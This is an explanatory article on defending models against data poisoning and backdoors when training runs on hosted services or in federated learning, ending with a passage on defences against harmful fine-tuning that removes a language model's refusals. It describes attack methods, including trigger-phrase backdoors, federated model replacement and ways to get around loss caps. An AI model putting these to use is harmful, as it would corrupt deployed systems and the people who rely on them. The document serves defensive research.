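# Training defences on hosted machine learning services and in federated learning, where engineers cannot freely change the training code

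## What training defences do and what access they need

A training defence is a measure engineers take before, during or after training a machine learning model to limit what hostile data or inputs can do to it. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) sorted more than 70 such defences from computer vision alone. Many of these defences assume that the defender runs the training code and can rewrite it.

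Many engineers are not in that position. Some are customers of a hosted training service, whose provider trains a model on its own machines or fine-tunes an existing one, meaning it continues the model's training on a smaller dataset. The most limited kind of service, a fine-tuning API, takes a data file and a few settings and returns access to the fine-tuned model. Other engineers use federated learning, which trains one shared model on data that stays with many clients, usually phones. Each client computes an update, meaning a change to the model's weights, and sends only that to a server. Customers of a hosted service can usually read all their training data but have little control over the training code, while engineers using federated learning generally have more control over the code but cannot read the clients' data.

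### Poisoning, backdoors and adversarial inputs

Poisoning means adding or altering training data, or updates computed from it, to change how the trained model behaves. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that floods a mailbox with spam containing a competitor's name. The spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's genuine promotions to the junk folder. Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy, which ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs and is much harder to notice.

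A backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe an early case in which a small yellow sticker made an image classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The classifier behaved normally without the sticker, so a test on clean images would have missed the backdoor.

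An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed, often very slightly, to make a trained model answer wrongly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes the use of such inputs as an evasion attack and cites printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer get past a face recognition system or impersonate someone else. The attacker does not need to tamper with training, but one of the main protections is to train the model differently.

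### One step of gradient descent, one round of federated averaging

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is on an example, and the gradient of that loss gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise it fastest. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, over and over. For a batch of $m$ examples, one step is

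$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta L(f_{\theta_t}(x_i), y_i)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate (the size of the step), $f$ for the model, $L$ for the loss, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for an example and its label. Every example counts once in the average, but an example with a long gradient pulls the weights further than one with a short gradient.

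A hypothetical software company wants to sort its support tickets by urgency. Its engineers use a hosted service to fine-tune a classifier on 40,000 labelled tickets from 2,000 business accounts, an average of 20 per account. Customers choose the urgency label when they file a ticket. Someone who controls 20 accounts therefore supplies about 400 examples, or 1% of the data, and could use them to plant a backdoor that sends any ticket containing a certain harmless-looking phrase to the front of the queue.

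In federated learning the gradient steps run on the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the usual method, federated averaging. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ runs gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, typically for many steps, and arrives at new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the results and gives clients with more data more weight:

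$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$$

Here $n_S$ is the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them, and $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update.

The standard application of federated learning is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word, because the text people type supplies its own labels and is too private to collect. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the production system that Google built for such tasks. Phones check in with the server only when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Tens of thousands may check in during one time window, and the server typically selects a few hundred for a round. Suppose a keyboard maker uses 300 phones per round, each with the same amount of text, so that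 each phone's update counts for 1/300 of the change. An attacker who controls one of those phones can multiply its update by 300, which cancels the division and moves the shared model nearly all the way to weights the attacker chose. Goldblum and colleagues discuss this attack as model replacement. The keyboard's engineers may not see the oversized update if they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

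### Defences before, during and after training

Cinà and colleagues divide defences by when they act. Before training, the defender cleans the data. During training, the defender changes the learning algorithm so that no malicious example can have much influence. After training, the defender examines or repairs the model, or screens its inputs.

**Data filtering** removes suspicious examples before the model learns from them, on the assumption that a poisoned example must differ from the rest to have any effect. A simple filter drops the examples farthest from the average of their class. Distances between raw images or texts mean little, so later filters compare the internal features that a neural network computes for each example.

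Attackers can evade anomaly detectors. In work that Goldblum and colleagues review, attackers did this by placing poisoned examples close to one another, so that each had near neighbours and none stood out. Attackers can also make the poison subtler, but subtler poison generally changes the model less.

**Per-example gradient clipping** shortens every gradient $g_i$ longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$ before averaging. The usual form also adds random noise to the result. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) explains that this combination, called DP-SGD, is the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any training outcome.

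Gradients must be clipped before they are averaged to reduce a poisoned example's influence relative to the others. *DataGuard* (2026), a paper on private training in hardware accelerators, distinguishes this per-example clipping from per-batch clipping, which shortens only the gradient of the batch as a whole. Suppose 99 gradients in a batch have length 1 and a poisoned one has length 50. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 reduces the poisoned example's influence to that of any other. Clipping the average shrinks all 100 contributions by the same factor, so the poisoned one keeps 50 times the influence of each of the others. The defender therefore needs the individual gradients, and according to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, many software libraries do not make these easy to get even for people who run their own training.

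Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested whether clipping stops poison in practice in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*. They first checked whether poisoned gradients look different from clean ones. They laid pictures of coats over pictures of dresses, labelled the blends as dresses, and added 100 of them to clothing image datasets. The poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones. The gap was wider when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data, because clean examples then produce only small gradients. The gap may also be wider in fine-tuning, which likewise starts from a trained model.

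Hong and colleagues then trained models with DP-SGD on poisoned data. DP-SGD halved the damage from randomly flipped labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. Against targeted attacks with several poisoned examples, it only raised the number the attacker needed. It did little against one strong indiscriminate attack, which they consider unrealistic. These results held even at settings too loose to give meaningful privacy. The largest models tested were convolutional networks for small images, so the results are better evidence for the principle than for how well clipping would protect a large language model.

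**Adversarial training** teaches the model on inputs that the training code has already altered to fool it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner search looks for the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered input.

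In code, adversarial training looks only slightly different from ordinary training. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) presents it as the same gradient descent step with $x_i + \delta_i^*$ in place of $x_i$. But the worst change $\delta_i^*$ depends on the current weights, so the code has to search for it again as training updates them, and engineers cannot save the full set in a data file beforehand. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, against the strongest attack they tried, and over 89% on handwritten digits. According to NIST, this kind of protection requires extra computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

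Defences after training are more varied. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign inputs to that class, since an unusually small one is probably a trigger. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, because they may contain a backdoor, and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. While the model is in use, STRIP blends each incoming input with several harmless ones and raises an alarm if the prediction hardly changes, a sign that a small part of the input determines the prediction. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence have beaten both Neural Cleanse and STRIP, according to the survey by Cinà and colleagues.

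### The four kinds of access

Whether a defender can use any of these methods depends, in the scheme of Cinà and colleagues, on four kinds of access:

- the training data, with whatever poison it contains;
- a separate validation set that the defender knows to be clean;
- control over the training procedure;
- the model's parameters, that is, its weights.

The table applies the scheme to eight defences. One of them, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a majority vote, so one poisoned example can change at most one vote. Another, Krum, is a form of robust aggregation, a rule for combining clients' updates that limits the effect of unusual ones. Krum selects an update that lies close to its nearest neighbours.

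| Defence | When it acts | Training data | Clean validation set | Training procedure | Model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier filtering | Before | Yes | In some versions | No | No |
| Per-example clipping | During | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial training | During | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | During | Yes | No | Several separate runs | No |
| Krum | During | No | No | Yes, on the server | Yes, and each client's update |
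| Neural Cleanse | After | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-pruning | After | No | Yes | No | Yes, and the ability to change them |
| STRIP | After | No | A few clean inputs | No | No, predictions are enough |

Krum fits the scheme badly. Cinà and colleagues designed the scheme for centralised training, and it has no column for access to individual updates, which Krum needs most.

The survey classifies Deep Partition Aggregation as robust training, a family it describes as needing both a change to the learning algorithm and access to the parameters. But the method does not change the individual training runs. A customer who can only upload files and start jobs could still split the data, pay for a training run on each part, and count the resulting models' votes.

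### Are defences during training possible once training is outsourced?

Cinà and colleagues conclude in the shorter article that defences during training are "infeasible when the learning phase is outsourced", because such defences need access to the training data and the ability to alter the model. They also treat federated learning as a special case of outsourcing in which every participant acts as the third party. On a strict reading, neither the makers of the ticket classifier nor those of the keyboard could use any of the defences in the middle of the table.

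In the outsourced setting that Cinà and colleagues consider, the customer hands over a dataset and a description of the model, and the trainer may be the attacker. The ticket classifier faces a milder threat, since its provider is presumably honest and the poison comes from the accounts. The argument still applies because it depends on who controls the training procedure, whether or not they are hostile. It is weaker where the customer and provider share control, for example if the service accepts the customer's own loss function or the provider agrees to clip gradients.

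The keyboard is an odder example of a system whose engineers cannot freely change the training code. In the system that Bonawitz and colleagues describe, the server sends every selected phone a plan containing the computation to run and instructions for running it, so the engineers do choose the training procedure, at least on phones that follow the plan.

The two sources also disagree about whether defenders can filter the data. The shorter article rules filtering out when training is outsourced and the defender does not control the data. The survey by Cinà and colleagues allows it in principle in every setting, but warns that an untrusted trainer could tamper with the data afterwards. The survey's view seems to fit the ticket classifier better, because its engineers hold all 40,000 examples before they upload anything. The keyboard's engineers never see what their users type, so any filter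 would have to run on the phones.

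## What hosted training services let a customer change

The ticket classifier's engineers can clean their 40,000 examples before uploading them. After that, the service they rent determines what they can change. Hosted services offer roughly four levels of control. In automated model building, the provider chooses the model and trains it on the customer's labelled data. A fine-tuning API lets the customer pick an existing model and a few settings. In a remote training loop, a program on the customer's computer directs every training step while the provider's machines do the heavy computation. Managed machines run training code that the customer wrote.

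| Level | Example | What the customer sets | What comes back | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated model building | Google's AutoML | Labelled data, the value to predict, a training budget | A trained model to query | The choice of model and the whole training procedure |
| Fine-tuning API | Google's tuning service for Gemini | Data files, a base model, three training settings | An address for querying the model, plus loss and accuracy during training | The loss function, the gradients and the weights |
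| Remote training loop | Tinker | The content of each batch, the loss function, the optimiser's settings | The probability the model gave each correct word or word piece, and a trained model | Each example's gradient, the model's internal values, the code on the server |
| Managed machines | Amazon SageMaker AI | All the training code, if the model's weights are public | Whatever the code saves | The hardware and the provider's own software |

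### Automated model building

AutoML is part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, a Google cloud platform formerly called Vertex AI. According to Promevo (2024), a reseller of Google's services, AutoML automates feature engineering (turning raw data into inputs a model can use), the search for good training settings and the choice of model.

Customers may not even have firm control of the time budget. In *Outdated Tutorial*, a post on a Google developer forum, a user following a fraud detection tutorial reported that jobs spent more than six hours searching for settings despite a one-hour budget. This is one person's experience, and the overrun may have been due to a fault.

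At this level, the ticket company would have no defence during training. An automated search usually compares candidate models on data held out from training, but this does little against a backdoor because a backdoored model still scores well on clean tickets. If the service picks the held-out tickets at random from the company's file, about 1% of them will be the attacker's, and a model that has learned the backdoor will score slightly better than one that has not.

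### Fine-tuning APIs

Google's service for Gemini, its main family of language models, is a typical fine-tuning API. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the customer uploads a file of prompts and correct answers, picks a base model and can add a second file for validation. There are three training settings:

- the number of epochs, or full passes through the data;
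- a multiplier on the recommended learning rate;
- the adapter size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the service trains while leaving the original model unchanged.

The customer gets an endpoint, an address for sending prompts to the tuned model, but not the weights. By default, the customer also gets endpoints for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Charts show the loss and the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly.

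OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* and AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* both list only a few settings. The AWS page covers Bedrock, the service that Amazon's cloud business offers for using and fine-tuning language models.

| Service and model | Main training settings |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Epochs, learning rate multiplier, adapter size |
| OpenAI, supervised fine-tuning | Epochs, learning rate multiplier, batch size |
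| Bedrock, Amazon Nova Lite, Micro and Pro | Epochs (1 to 5), learning rate (0.000001 to 0.0001), warm-up steps (0 to 100) |
| Bedrock, Anthropic's Claude 3 | Epochs (1 to 10), learning rate multiplier (0.1 to 2), batch size (4 to 256), two rules for stopping early |
| Bedrock, Meta's Llama 3.1 | Epochs (1 to 10), learning rate (0.000005 to 0.1), batch size (fixed at 1) |

All of these settings act on the whole dataset. In the formula for a gradient descent step, the learning rate is $\eta$ and the batch size is $m$. The number of epochs determines how many steps the service takes, and the adapter size determines how many weights training can change. None of these settings shortens or removes a single example's gradient $g_i$. If the ticket company wants one account to have less influence, it has to change the training file.

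OpenAI also offers two training methods that give the customer slightly more control. One, direct preference optimisation, trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its beta setting controls how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. A high beta should limit how much the model learns from poisoned pairs, but it limits learning from honest pairs equally.

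In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The customer can influence training by supplying the grader as a Python script, but OpenAI decides how scores become gradients. A grader that checks answers against the labels in a poisoned file will also reward the poisoned answers.

### OpenAI's withdrawal and what other providers still offer

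OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in three steps, according to the timeline that OpenAI has published:

- **7 May 2026:** organisations that had never run fine-tuning lost the ability to create jobs.
- **2 July 2026:** organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it too.
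- **6 January 2027:** the remaining active customers will lose it.

Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until OpenAI shuts down the base model. Those based on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions are due to stop on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last customers lose access to training. OpenAI notes that some developers may be able to keep using a model for longer by arranging dedicated capacity. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) listed fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini among those due to stop earlier, in October 2026.

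These dates matter because cleaning a data file helps only if the customer can train again. If the ticket company used OpenAI and discovered the attacker's 20 accounts on 7 January, it could delete their tickets from the data file but could not retrain the classifier there. It could only screen incoming tickets or stop using the model.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting them is now cheaper and faster, so fewer tasks need fine-tuning.

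Google and AWS still sell fine-tuning. Google made supervised fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google also offers training on preferred and rejected answers, which Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova models, several Llama 3 models and one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS added reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2025, at first only for Nova 2 Lite, according to *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025).

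### Remote training loops

Thinking Machines released Tinker, a remote training loop, in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* reports that it trains adapters for open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Customers run a Python script on their own computer, and the script calls a few operations on Thinking Machines' servers. The main operations, listed in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, include computing gradients for a batch of examples, updating the weights, and exporting the model for use.

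Because the script chooses every batch, the customer can change the data during training. The customer can also give examples different weights. The standard loss in Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* multiplies each token's loss by a weight that the customer supplies. The weight is normally 0 or 1, to mark which tokens the model should learn from, but fractions also work. A weight of 0.1 on every ticket from newly opened accounts would cut those tickets' gradients to a tenth.

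A Tinker script could also carry out a limited form of adversarial training by rewording tickets between steps, scoring each version with the current model and training on those the model gets most wrong. Adversarial training usually finds such inputs faster by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Tinker's documented training operations do not return that gradient, so the script would have to search by trial and error.

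### How Tinker runs a loss function it never receives

Tinker also accepts loss functions that customers write themselves. The function never leaves the customer's computer. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains the procedure in five steps:

1. The customer's computer prepares a batch of examples and sends it to the server.
2. The server runs the model and returns the log-probability of each target token. This is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token: 0 for certainty, and more negative the less likely the model thought it.
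3. The customer's computer applies the custom function to these numbers to get the loss.
4. The customer's computer works out how much the loss would change with a small change in each log-probability, and sends those rates of change to the server.
5. The server runs the model again on a simpler loss built from those rates, and computes the gradient for the weights.

The simpler loss in step 5 is a linear surrogate. Write $\ell_j(\theta)$ for the log-probability of token $j$ and $L(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n)$ for the customer's loss. The rates that the customer sends are $c_j = \partial L / \partial \ell_j$, computed at the current weights $\theta_t$. The server treats them as fixed numbers and uses

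$$S(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, \ell_j(\theta)$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the customer's loss at the current weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L\,\big|_{\theta_t} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_j}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_j(\theta_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\, \nabla_\theta \ell_j(\theta_t) = \nabla_\theta S\,\big|_{\theta_t}$$

So the two losses have the same gradient at $\theta_t$, even though their values usually differ. Thinking Machines gives the squared log-probability as an example of a custom loss. For a single token with $\ell = -0.5$, the custom loss is $\ell^2 = 0.25$ and its slope is $2\ell = -1$. The surrogate is then $-1 \times \ell = 0.5$, twice the custom loss, but its slope is also $-1$, and gradient descent uses only the slope. The gradients match only at the current weights, so Tinker repeats the exchange for every batch.

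A custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of a built-in one and up to 3 times as long. The extra computation comes from a second forward pass. The 1.5 figure makes sense if a forward and a backward pass take about the same amount of computation, which is roughly true when training only a small adapter.

Thinking Machines attributes the extra time to scheduling. According to its *Under the Hood*, the servers work in fixed rounds called clock cycles. A script that waits for one result before sending its next request misses a cycle and needs three cycles for work that could fit into one. A custom loss must wait this way between steps 2 and 5, which probably explains the factor of three.

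Fireworks AI and Together AI sell similar services. Fireworks AI also runs the customer's function on the customer's machine and gives the same cost figures. Together AI advertises that customers can write their own training loops in *Together Post-Training* for open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

### Capping each example's loss

One defence that a custom loss makes possible is a cap. Suppose the ticket classifier answers with a single token for the urgency level. Its ordinary loss on ticket $i$ is then $L_i = -\ell_i$, and the engineers replace the sum of these losses with

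$$L = \sum_i \min(L_i,\, 2)$$

A batch of three tickets has losses of 0.4, 0.9 and 6.0:

| Probability the model gives the recorded label | Ordinary loss | Capped loss | Rate $c_i$ sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1 |
| 41% | 0.9 | 0.9 | −1 |
| 0.25% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The total falls from 7.3 to 3.3. Above the cap, small changes in the model's answer leave the loss at 2, so the ticket with a loss of 6.0 contributes no gradient. A loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%, so training ignores every ticket whose recorded label the model currently gives a lower probability than that.

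How the engineers average the losses also affects how much each ticket counts. Fireworks can divide a batch's gradient by the number of examples with a nonzero gradient, which here is two. If the engineers' own function averaged over the whole batch, it would divide by three, and the two remaining tickets would count for less. Fireworks warns customers not to combine its division with their own averaging.

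The cap works best against mislabelled tickets when the model is already fairly good. For example, an attacker might file a routine request to change a billing address, add the trigger phrase and mark the ticket urgent. If the model gives "urgent" a 1% chance, its loss on that ticket is 4.6, which is above the cap, so it learns nothing from the ticket. The clothing experiments by Hong and colleagues are consistent with this, since poisoned gradients stood out more after the model had learned the clean data.

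An attacker who knows about the cap could get around it by starting with borderline tickets. If the model gives "urgent" a 20% chance, the loss is 1.6 and the ticket counts. As the model learns from these tickets to link the phrase with urgency, its losses on the more obvious poison also fall, and some may drop below the cap. The attacker could also put the phrase in tickets that really are urgent. These have low losses from the start, but the model tends to learn less from the phrase when the rest of the text already explains the label.

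The cap also causes a problem at the start of training. A model that guesses evenly among eight urgency levels has a loss of 2.08 on every ticket, so with a cap of 2 it would never learn anything. The engineers would have to train without the cap at first, and the poisoned tickets would have their full effect during that time. They could avoid this by starting with a few hundred tickets that they have checked by hand.

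The cap also removes honest tickets that the model finds hard. A hospital might write "screens blank on ward 4" and correctly mark the ticket urgent. If the model has seen few such terse messages and gives the label a 2% chance, the loss is 3.9. The cap will drop the ticket on every pass until the model learns from similar tickets, which may never happen if their losses are all above the cap too. If 2% of the honest tickets are like this, the company discards about 790 of them to keep out at most 400 poisoned ones.

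The engineers can sometimes tell hard but legitimate tickets from the attacker's, because they compute the losses themselves and know which account sent each ticket. The legitimate ones should come from many accounts, while the attacker's come from only 20.

### Per-example clipping and penalties on internal activations

Tinker has no setting for per-example gradient clipping. The only clipping option in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams*, generated from version 0.30.4 of the software, limits the length of the global gradient, which is per-batch clipping.

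A custom loss can guarantee a limit on what an example contributes only with a rate of zero, as in the capped example. The customer controls the rates $c_j$ but never sees the gradients $\nabla_\theta \ell_j$ that the server multiplies them by, and those gradients can be any length.

A customer could come close to per-example clipping by putting a single example in each batch, since the global gradient is then that example's gradient. But training would be very slow, because Thinking Machines notes that a small batch takes as long per step as a large one. The ticket company needs 400 steps for one pass through its data with 100 tickets per batch, and would need 40,000 with one ticket per batch. If a step took ten seconds, one pass would go from just over an hour to more than four and a half days.

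The result would also differ from true per-example clipping, because the weights would change after every ticket and Tinker's optimiser, Adam, rescales each update using a running average of recent gradients. The customer could not turn this into DP-SGD either, because the documented settings include no way to add noise to the gradients.

Some other defences penalise the model's internal activations, the values it computes between input and output. Neither Tinker nor Fireworks supports this through a custom loss, because the loss function receives only the batch and the log-probabilities.

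### Managed machines

All of these defences become possible when the provider runs the customer's own code on a model with public weights. With Amazon SageMaker AI, for example, a customer can supply a training script and choose the machines. AWS starts the machines, runs the script and stores the output. Google offers a similar service called custom training, which AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) describes as giving control over the machine learning framework. The customer has to write and debug the defence, and make it work across many processors if the model is large. The customer also has to trust the provider not to read the data or alter the run, because the provider still operates the hardware.

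Renting the machine gives customers less control when the model is closed. AWS also lets customers train its Nova models on SageMaker, using recipes that AWS prepares. *Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI* (2025) lists several methods, including continued pre-training and preference optimisation, and for some of them the customer can train either all the weights or only a small part. Customers then run the finished model through Bedrock, where they can pay per request only if they used one of the lighter methods. SageMaker offers much more choice than the three settings that Bedrock offers for several Nova models, but customers must still choose among AWS's procedures.

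### Why providers set these limits

Providers give some reasons themselves. Thinking Machines presents Tinker as a way to spare customers the complexity of training across many machines. It also says that models from different customers share the same pool of machines, which keeps them busy even when one customer uses small batches or pauses between steps. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, the small adapters that Tinker trains make this sharing possible, and sharing reduces costs.

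Other reasons can be inferred from what the services offer, the most obvious being secrecy. Google and OpenAI keep their models' weights private, and detailed gradients or internal activations could reveal something about them. The most flexible services train open-weight models, which leave little to keep secret. Nebius' *How to fine-tune your custom model*, for instance, shows customers how to download the checkpoints they have trained.

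Secrecy does not explain every limit, though. Google Cloud lets customers set the batch size only for open models, even though a batch size reveals nothing about the weights. OpenAI and Bedrock both let customers set it for some closed models. Google may want fewer settings to test and support.

Preventing misuse is another plausible reason, since a customer who controls the loss function could more easily train a model to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse. This applies less to open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain elsewhere. Security is probably why Tinker and Fireworks leave the customer's function on the customer's computer, because running strangers' code on shared machines would put other customers at risk.

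The most likely reason Tinker lacks per-example clipping is that it would take extra memory or computation on machines that other customers are using at the same time. Thinking Machines could add a setting for it without revealing any secret weights.

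## Defences that only the provider can install

Only the provider of a fine-tuning API can change the loss function or the gradients, so much recent research on fine-tuning services treats the provider as the defender. A customer uploads a file that may contain harmful examples. The provider has full control of training and must return a model that has learned the customer's task and is still safe.

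Safe here means that the model still refuses dangerous requests. Developers teach models to refuse during safety alignment, but later fine-tuning can undo that training. A small number of harmful examples, which pair a dangerous request with an answer that complies, can be enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. The attacker here is a customer who adds harmful examples on purpose, whereas with the ticket classifier it is someone whose data the customer collected.

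Providers can screen uploaded files, but *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that screening examples one at a time cannot reliably prevent misuse. The four defences described here change how the model is trained. Their developers all measure safety with a harmful score, the percentage of answers to dangerous requests that a separate moderation model flags as harmful.

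### Making harmful examples harder to learn from

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) defends the model in two stages. The first is an alignment stage, which the provider runs once, before any customer uploads data. It needs a set of dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal and a compliant answer.

Alignment training lowers $L_{\text{align}}$, the loss on the refusals. Antibody also tries to make $L_{\text{harm}}$, the loss on the compliant answers, flat around the current weights. Gradient descent follows slopes, so where the harmful loss is flat, a harmful example has a short gradient and hardly moves the model. The measure of flatness is

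$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi - \theta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

This is the furthest the harmful loss could fall if the weights moved a distance of at most $\rho$. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so the provider takes a single step of length $\rho$ down the slope of the harmful loss. The weights after that step, $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, imitate a model that has started to learn from harmful data. Antibody trains this imitation to give generic refusals too, which adds a third term:

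$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\, L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{refusal}}\, L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

The provider fixes $\lambda_{\text{refusal}}$ in advance and recalculates $\lambda_t$ at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

Here $a_t$ sets how much progress towards flatness each step must make. If learning to refuse already makes that much progress, $\lambda_t$ is zero. Otherwise $\lambda_t$ is just large enough to make up the difference.

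Nguyen and colleagues measured gradients at the start of fine-tuning. Harmful examples had smaller gradients than harmless ones after Antibody's alignment stage. After ordinary alignment, the harmful examples had large gradients, like the poisoned images that Hong and colleagues measured.

### Weighting examples during fine-tuning

Short gradients can still add up over many steps, so Antibody's second stage weights every example in the customer's file. For a request $x_i$ with the uploaded answer $y_i$, the provider compares the probability $\pi$ that the model gives this answer with the probability it gives a generic refusal $y_r$:

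$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(r_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(r_j/\tau)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_{i} w_i\, g_i$$

The sums run over the batch, $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's average loss per token, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. The step is ordinary gradient descent except that $w_i$ replaces the equal share $1/m$. An aligned model assigns a higher probability to refusing a dangerous request than to complying with it, so harmful examples get low scores.

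Suppose a batch contains two harmless examples with scores of 2 and 1 and a harmful one with a score of −3. With $\tau = 1$, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, whereas ordinary training would give each a third. But one harmless example now counts nearly three times as much as the other, so Antibody, like a capped loss, may slow learning from harmless examples that the model finds hard.

The weights would also give the ticket classifier some protection. A refusal is about equally unlikely for every ticket, so the weight depends mostly on the probability of the recorded label. The weights would therefore act much like the capped loss, and an attacker could get around them in the same way.

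Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, learn the weights during fine-tuning. Their method, Bayesian Data Scheduler, needs a set of refusals but no harmful answers. It trains on the refusals and the customer's file together. Leaving out constants and the random noise that the method adds to its updates, it minimises

$$\sum_{j} \ell(z_j^{\text{safe}}; \theta) + \sum_i \sigma_i\, \ell(z_i; \theta)$$

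where $z_j^{\text{safe}}$ is a refusal example, $z_i$ is an example from the customer's file, $\ell$ is the loss, and the weights $\sigma_i$ add up to 1. Behind each weight is an adjustable number, which changes at every step in proportion to

$$-\sigma_i\left(\ell_i - \sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k\right)$$

An example therefore loses weight if its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight if its loss is below. The model learns to refuse at the same time, which keeps the loss on harmful examples high. The comparison with the average is important because when Hu and colleagues used a version in which weights could only fall, the harmful score was 16.7% instead of 1.2%.

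Much of the protection seems to come from the refusals. On a file in which 30% of the examples were harmful, Hu and colleagues got a harmful score of 78.1% without the refusals, 11.2% with refusals but no weighting, and 1.2% with both. An honest customer who worries about harmful examples in data collected from others could get part of this benefit by adding refusals to the file.

Both weighting schemes rely on the probabilities that the model assigns to answers, so a Tinker customer could use similar weights but could not add the noise that Bayesian Data Scheduler adds.

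### Constraining attention and the final hidden state

Two other defences penalise values inside the model, which neither a fine-tuning API nor Tinker makes available to customers.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, work with attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of attention to a single token, usually the first, which researchers call an attention sink. For each head $h$, Liu and colleagues measure the average attention $\alpha_h$ that the other tokens give to the sink. They then subtract its value on refusals from its value on harmful answers:

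$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

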